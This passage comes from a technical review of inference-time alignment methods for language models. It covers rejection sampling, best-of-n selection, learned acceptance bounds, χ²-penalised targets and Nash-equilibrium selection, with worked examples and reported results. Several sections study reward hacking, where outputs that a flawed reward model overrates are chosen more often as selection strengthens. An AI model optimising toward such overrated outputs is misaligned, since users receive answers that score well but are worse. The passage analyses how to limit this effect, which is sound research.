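A language model's next-token predictions tend to be confident within a phrase and uncertain at the start of the next one. The first step therefore tends to end segments at natural breaks, so the reward model scores a more complete thought.

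The threshold τ replaces the highest possible reward in the exact test. Li and colleagues set it to an expected average reward and raise it as the text grows, because longer texts tend to score higher. Many segments can exceed an average, so the test clips the target distribution, as rejection sampling does when M is too low. With their setting of β = 0.7, a segment one point below τ still passes 24% of the time, although they write that the test ensures rewards no lower than τ.

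The method would be inexact even with a valid upper bound, because it uses the reward model's score where exact sampling requires the value of the unfinished text. Li and colleagues assume that the score at a natural break approximates the average final reward. In support, they show that scores at these breaks correlate more strongly with final scores than scores at fixed lengths do. They also found that the reward model picked the better of two responses almost as accurately from such segments as from full responses. These results support using the score to rank texts, but the tilted distribution also depends on the size of the gaps between values, which a correlation doesn't test.

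The measured savings were large. The table gives averages for responses of up to 128 tokens, with the time for 100 responses:

| Model and method | Tokens generated per response | Reward model calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| Llama-7B, whole-response rejection | 2,554 | 20 | 224 |
| Llama-7B, segments | 833 | 39 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 237 |
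| Mistral-7B, whole-response rejection | 1,678 | 15 | 176 |
| Mistral-7B, segments | 548 | 27 | 48 |

The method is harder to run on several prompts at once because their segments end at different points. In a simple version that ended all the segments together, going from one prompt to four raised the tokens per response from 568 to 927 and lowered the mean reward from 12.2 to 9.7.

### Learning a bound for every step

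In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) start from a procedure that, at each step, accepts the proposed continuation with probability equal to its value divided by a bound. If the values are correct and the bound is valid, the finished outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly.

How many draws this saves depends on the bound. In the four-completion example at β = 1, no value can exceed e³, so a program could use e³ as the bound at both steps. It would then need an average of 5.9 draws of the first token and 5.9 of the rest, the same as when it tests whole completions. If it used the largest value available at each step instead, it would need an average of 1.7 draws of the first token and 3.1 of the rest.

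For a real model, nobody knows the largest value available at each step. Madhow and colleagues use finished outputs and their rewards to train a model that estimates the values, then learn a bound that depends on the unfinished output. The user sets δ, the highest acceptable probability that a proposal exceeds its bound. The Chernoff inequality, a standard limit on the probability of large values, determines how much margin to add and gives the method its name. A larger δ allows lower bounds, which require fewer draws but clip the target more.

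They tested this on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. The task was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, with a third of a point for each correct letter. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Mean reward | Queries to the base model, relative to one unguided output |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Stepwise test, one bound for all steps | 0.923 | 12.60 |
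| Stepwise test, learned bounds | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The last column excludes the compute used to train and run the value model. The learned bounds gave nearly the same reward as the single bound with about an eighth as many queries.

Madhow and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two stepwise samplers. The bound grows with δ and the number of steps. At δ = 0.5 it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the close match found here by experiment.

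Errors in the estimated values separately add to the distance from the true tilted distribution. The proven upper bound on this added distance is the combined estimation error times e^(2B)/2, where B is the largest absolute value of reward/β. With B = 3, the multiplier is about 200, so the bound is informative only if the combined error is below 0.005. The theory also covers models that generate text from left to right, but the experiments used only diffusion models.

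## What an imperfect reward model does to the method (2022 to 2026)

Von Neumann's method calculates the target density correctly for every candidate. A reward model only estimates how good a completion is, so a sampler can match its target distribution exactly even when that target is wrong.

Suppose the reward model in the four-completion example overrates D. It still gives D a score of 3, but D's true reward is 0, perhaps because it is a fluent answer with an invented source. The other three scores are correct. Best-of-n then gives these results:

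| n | Share of D | Mean score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 0.08 |

The score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at n = 6 and then falls far below that of unfiltered completions. This is reward hacking, which many papers call overoptimization.

Random acceptance doesn't prevent it. With the correct r_max, the program samples exactly from the reward-tilted distribution, which has a mean true reward of 0.88 at β = 1, 0.60 at β = 0.5 and 0.11 at β = 0.25. Setting r_max too low makes the sampling inexact but can raise the mean true reward. At β = 1, if r_max is 2 instead of 3, the program returns D too rarely, and the mean rises from 0.88 to 1.09. The completions with the highest scores have the largest ratios of target to base probability, so capping the ratios limits the harm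 from overrated completions. Some later methods cap them deliberately.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, marking the higher-scoring completion in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them to select completions from GPT-3 models.

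For best-of-n, the gain in true reward over the base model closely followed

gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if the peak came at 2 nats, or n = 19, the whole gain would be gone at 8 nats, or n ≈ 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

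Larger reward models and more training comparisons both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Selecting among a larger language model's outputs brought a smaller gain than selecting among a smaller model's, but the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Simple random errors can't explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the reward and the noise are normally distributed. If their variances are equal, half of any increase in the score is, on average, a real improvement. Selecting for higher scores then raises the expected true reward by less than it raises the score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that something besides noise is involved. In the four-completion example,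 the whole error is in the completion with the highest score.

With reinforcement learning, the true reward also rose and then fell, but the model moved further from the base model to reach the same true reward. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the true reward at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

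The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. The pattern also held for reward tilting, and for noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's preference.

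For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well as the square root, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favour the square root for the two larger models.

Aouad and colleagues also derive this rule from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward. A set of m comparisons involves at most 2m responses, and the best of k such responses beats the average by about √(2 ln k) standard deviations. The KL divergence K similarly limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. They conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because allowing more than that only leads to reward hacking. However, comparisons in this theory give no information about responses outside the data, whereas the trained reward models had to score new ones. The good fit is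 therefore useful evidence for the rule but doesn't confirm the explanation.

### Sampling when the ratio has no useful limit

The largest ratios of target to base probability also determine how many draws sampling needs. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, studied this number when the ratios have no upper limit, allowing a small error δ in total variation distance from the target.

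Their method picks a cut-off M, removes from the target every outcome with a ratio above M, and runs von Neumann's test on the rest. Error comes from the probability that the target gives to the removed outcomes, and from the chance that the program rejects all n draws, which is at most about e^(−n/M).

To choose M, we need to know how much of the target's probability can lie above the cut-off. The χ² divergence of the target p from the proposal q is

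χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y) − 1)².

The average ratio p/q over draws from the target is 1 + χ². At most a tenth of the target's probability can have a ratio more than ten times this average, so a cut-off of M = (1 + χ²)/δ keeps the removed part below δ. The KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee, with a cut-off of about exp(KL/δ), because it averages only the logarithm of the ratio.

For an error of 0.1, a target with a χ² divergence of 9 needs a cut-off of 100, while one with a KL divergence of 2 nats may need about e^20, or 485 million. Block and Polyanskiy prove that some targets need nearly this many draws, whatever rule picks the output. Von Neumann's test is therefore close to the best possible method, but a target with a small KL divergence from the base model may still take many draws to sample.

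### Coverage and reward error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used this analysis to study selection with an imperfect reward model. They consider one prompt at a time and compare the output of a method with that of some better model p. The loss is the shortfall in mean true reward compared with p. It depends on two quantities:

- The reward error, ε² = Σ q(y) × (score − true reward)², is the mean squared error of the scores on the base model's own completions.
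- The coverage coefficient, Cov = Σ p(y)²/q(y), is the average of p/q over the better model's completions. It is 1 if p and q are the same, and a high value means that the base model rarely writes what the better model would write.

In the example, only D has an error, so ε² is 0.05 × 3² = 0.45. The best possible model always returns C, and its coverage coefficient is 1/0.15 = 6.7.

A reward model can be accurate on typical completions and still be wrong about the ones most likely to be selected. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on completions from p is at most √(Cov × ε²). Huang and colleagues prove that for every method, however much computation it uses, there are cases in which its loss is at least a quarter of this bound.

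For best-of-n, they prove that once n is large enough compared with the coverage coefficient, the loss is at most a constant times

R × Cov × ln(R/ε)/n + √(n × ε²),

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term covers the risk that none of the n draws is as good as the better model's output, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term covers reward hacking. Best-of-n never makes a completion more than n times as probable as before, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n, and the average size of its error is at most √(n × ε²).

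Suppose R = 1, Cov = 10 and ε = 0.01. Without the logarithm and the constant, the sum of the two terms is 1.03 at n = 10 and 0.20 at n = 100. It reaches its minimum of 0.19 near n = 159, then rises to 1.00 at n = 10,000. By comparison, √(Cov × ε²) is 0.03.

With the best n, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithms, whereas √(Cov × ε²) shrinks in proportion to ε. Making ε 1,000 times smaller would reduce the best-of-n bound only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues show that no choice of n avoids this gap in general, because for every n there are cases in which best-of-n loses about ε^(2/3). But when the maximum of p/q over all completions is moderate, they found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best any method can do.

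### A target that rises in a straight line

To close the gap, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a χ² penalty. Their target maximises

mean score − β × half the χ² divergence from the base model.

The solution is

p(y) = q(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where r is the reward model's score and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio of target to base probability rises in a straight line with the score, instead of exponentially. If we add 10 to every score, λ also rises by 10 and the target doesn't change.

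At β = 0.75 in the four-completion example, λ is exactly 0. The target is then the distribution from the start of the report, proportional to base probability times reward. At other settings, with D overrated as before, the method gives:

| β | A | B | C | D | Mean score | Mean true reward | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.338 | 0.163 | 1.54 | 1.05 | 3.3 |
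| 0.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 1.95 | 1.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 0 | 20.0 |

The method, which Huang and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism, samples from this target by random acceptance:

1. Draw N completions and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max(0, (r − λ)/β) average 1 over these completions.
3. Set M = (R − λ)/β, the weight of a completion with the highest possible reward.
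4. Draw completions from the base model and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M. Return the first one accepted.
5. If N draws in a row fail, return one more draw without testing it.

This is von Neumann's test with a valid M, apart from the estimated λ and the limit on the number of draws.

The straight line also keeps M small. If rewards run from 0 to R, λ can't be below −β, because then every weight would exceed 1 and their average couldn't be 1. So M is at most R/β + 1. For the reward-tilted distribution, M can be close to exp(R/β), because Z is close to 1 when nearly all completions score 0 and a very rare one scores R. With R/β = 10, M is at most 11 for the straight line but can be close to 22,000 for the reward-tilted distribution.

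However, the two methods select with different strengths at the same β. The tilted distribution needs more draws partly because it gives much more weight to the top scores. If D's score were 10, the tilted distribution at β = 1 would return D 99.8% of the time, and the χ² target would return it 49% of the time.

The method is pessimistic in that it allows for the worst error the scores could contain. Half the χ² divergence equals (Cov − 1)/2, so the penalty directly limits the coverage coefficient, and with it the possible error √(Cov × ε²). A KL penalty is weaker against rare completions, because one made 1,000 times as probable counts as 1,000 in the average that defines Cov, but only as ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 in the average that defines the KL divergence.

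Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the method's loss is at most a constant times √(Cov × ε²), and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The method needs about R × √Cov/ε draws, or 316 for the figures above, while best-of-n performs best at 159. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes.

The right β depends on the reward error and the coverage coefficient, which a developer usually doesn't know. The last row of the table shows that the method is as vulnerable as best-of-n if β is too small.

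### The experiments on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using several language models and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, with a budget of 8,192 completions per problem. The reward models run from the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, to the largest:

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini: best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini: χ² target | Mistral-7B: best-of-n | Mistral-7B: χ² target |
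|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

Best-of-n did worse than not selecting at all with the weakest reward model, and the χ² target prevented this. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the χ² target or better, even at n = 8,192.

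The comparison favours the χ² target because the researchers chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that the two methods perform similarly when n is also well chosen, and they attribute this to GSM8K answers being either right or wrong. If the better model is the base model restricted to right answers, the ratio p/q is the same for every right answer, as with any hard filter. The ratio's average and maximum are therefore equal, which is the exception in which best-of-n is already close to optimal.

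### Judging by win rate instead

Block, who worked on the 2025 paper, later argued that its case against best-of-n depends on how performance is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the win rate against a draw from the base model instead of the mean true reward. Sriraman and Block point out that people usually judge open-ended answers by comparing them, and that reward models also learn from comparisons, so it is unclear what a numerical true reward would mean.

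They also change the measure of reward error to pairwise error, the probability that the reward model and the true reward rank two draws from the base model differently. A pair that is tied under only one of them counts as half. In the example, the reward model wrongly ranks D above B and C, and it fails to rank D equal to A. These pairs have probabilities of 0.03, 0.015 and 0.05, so the pairwise error is 0.03 + 0.015 + 0.05/2 = 0.07.

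If D's score were 30 instead of 3, the squared error would rise from 0.45 to 45, but the pairwise error and the output of best-of-n wouldn't change. Conversely, when many completions are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can reverse many comparisons.

To measure coverage, Sriraman and Block use the part of the better model's distribution that remains after capping its ratio to the base model at M:

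E_M = Σ max(0, p(y) − M × q(y)).

With these definitions, they prove that the shortfall in win rate under best-of-n is at most a constant times

n × e × ln(1/e) + E_M, with M = n/ln(1/e),

where e is the pairwise error. The first term again covers reward hacking and grows with n.

The second term comes from an imaginary rejection sampler that uses the better model's distribution to pick from the same n draws. With enough draws, its output nearly matches that distribution, except for the part above the cap. Best-of-n always returns a completion that the reward model scores at least as high as the sampler's choice.

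They also prove that every method has cases where it loses at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M × e + E_M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so it is essentially optimal by this measure. The earlier proof against best-of-n used rare completions on which the score and the true reward differ greatly. These can change the mean reward a lot but hardly affect the win rate, which counts every loss equally.

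A large n still leads to reward hacking. In the four-completion example, the true win rate against the base model rises from 50% at n = 1 to 69% at n = 6, then falls to 30% at n = 64. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that draws N completions and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. As N grows, the variant's output approaches that of the threshold filter that keeps the top 1/M of completions, but the variant sets the cut-off automatically from the completions drawn for each prompt.

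With M = 5, the top fifth of the example consists of C and D, in proportions of 0.75 and 0.25. As more completions are drawn, the mean true reward approaches 1.50 and the win rate approaches 76%, and reward hacking does not return. A poor choice of M still does harm, since M = 20 would leave only D. Sriraman and Block prove that with the right M, the variant matches the guarantee for best-of-n, and that increasing N never weakens the variant's guarantee. They also construct cases in which the χ² target has a far worse win rate than their variant, whatever the value of β. They still expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune n.

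The two papers' theorems are compatible because they have different assumptions and goals. Huang and colleagues assume a small squared error and aim for a high mean reward, while Sriraman and Block assume a small pairwise error and aim for a high win rate. A small pairwise error can't guarantee a high mean reward, because it doesn't measure how bad the worst mistakes are. For a system that gives medical advice, the mean reward may be the better measure, since a dangerous answer does far more harm than a slightly clumsy one.

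The GSM8K results can't settle the dispute, because when answers are only right or wrong, the mean reward and the win rate measure essentially the same thing, and both theories predict that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. A test that could settle it would need rewards with many levels and some large errors among the rare completions. Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't include one.

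Other researchers are looking for a common framework. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) bounds the loss in true reward for any method that reweights the base model's completions, including best-of-n and the χ² target.

### Lowering the scores of unusual completions

Another approach keeps best-of-n but corrects the scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the χ² target is too conservative because it penalises every unusual completion, including the good ones. They subtract a penalty from each score based on how uncertain that score seems.

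The penalty is the size of the error a small network makes when predicting the reward model's internal features from a prompt and completion. The network is trained only on typical completions from the base model, so its predictions are usually worse for unusual ones.

They trained the network on GSM8K problems, then used it with the OASST reward model to select answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy at the best n and at n = 512:

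| Test | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the other two tests, returning the most typical completion without using the reward model's score gave the best results. The penalty seems to carry over to new kinds of problem better than the score. However, these results come from one weak reward model, and Huang and colleagues found little reward hacking on GSM8K with stronger ones.

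The choice of features to predict also matters. When Yu and colleagues had the network predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was at most 74.9%.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) retrains the reward model in rounds. Each round uses best-of-n, which the paper calls rejection sampling, to pick the completions that the current reward model scores highest. Training then lowers their scores relative to those of ordinary completions, while still requiring the reward model to predict the human comparisons well. A completion can therefore keep a high score only if the comparisons support it.

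This raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries of Reddit posts from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning on the new scores without a KL penalty. The trained model moved far from the original and still wrote good summaries, so a large KL divergence doesn't by itself mean reward hacking. Their theoretical guarantee covers only kinds of completions that are well represented in the comparison data.

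### Selecting without a single score

All these methods assume that one number per completion can represent people's preferences, which may not be possible for a group. If majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, no scores can reproduce all three results.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) therefore uses a model that estimates how often people would prefer one completion to another. Its Best-of-Nash method draws N completions, compares every pair, and finds a random mixture of them that no completion in the pool beats more than half the time. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither of two players choosing completions to win comparisons could gain by switching. For the three completions above, if all the majorities are the same size, the method returns each one a third of the time. Like classical rejection sampling, it chooses its output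 at random, but its probabilities come from the equilibrium rather than an acceptance test.

Hosseini and colleagues measure how far the output is from a true equilibrium on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that this gap is at most three times the product of the preference model's error and the largest coverage coefficient that any model could have, and that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their proof, too, uses an imaginary rejection sampler to compare the completions in the pool with those outside it.

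The coverage condition is very demanding. The coefficient is largest for a model that always returns the base model's rarest completion, where it equals one divided by that completion's probability. In the four-completion example, this maximum is 20, so the preference model's error must be below 1/60 for the bound to be informative. With 10^500 possible texts, the maximum is at least 10^500, and the bound is useless. In experiments on three preference datasets, however, outputs from Hosseini and colleagues' method clearly beat the base model's, and on Reddit summaries they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.
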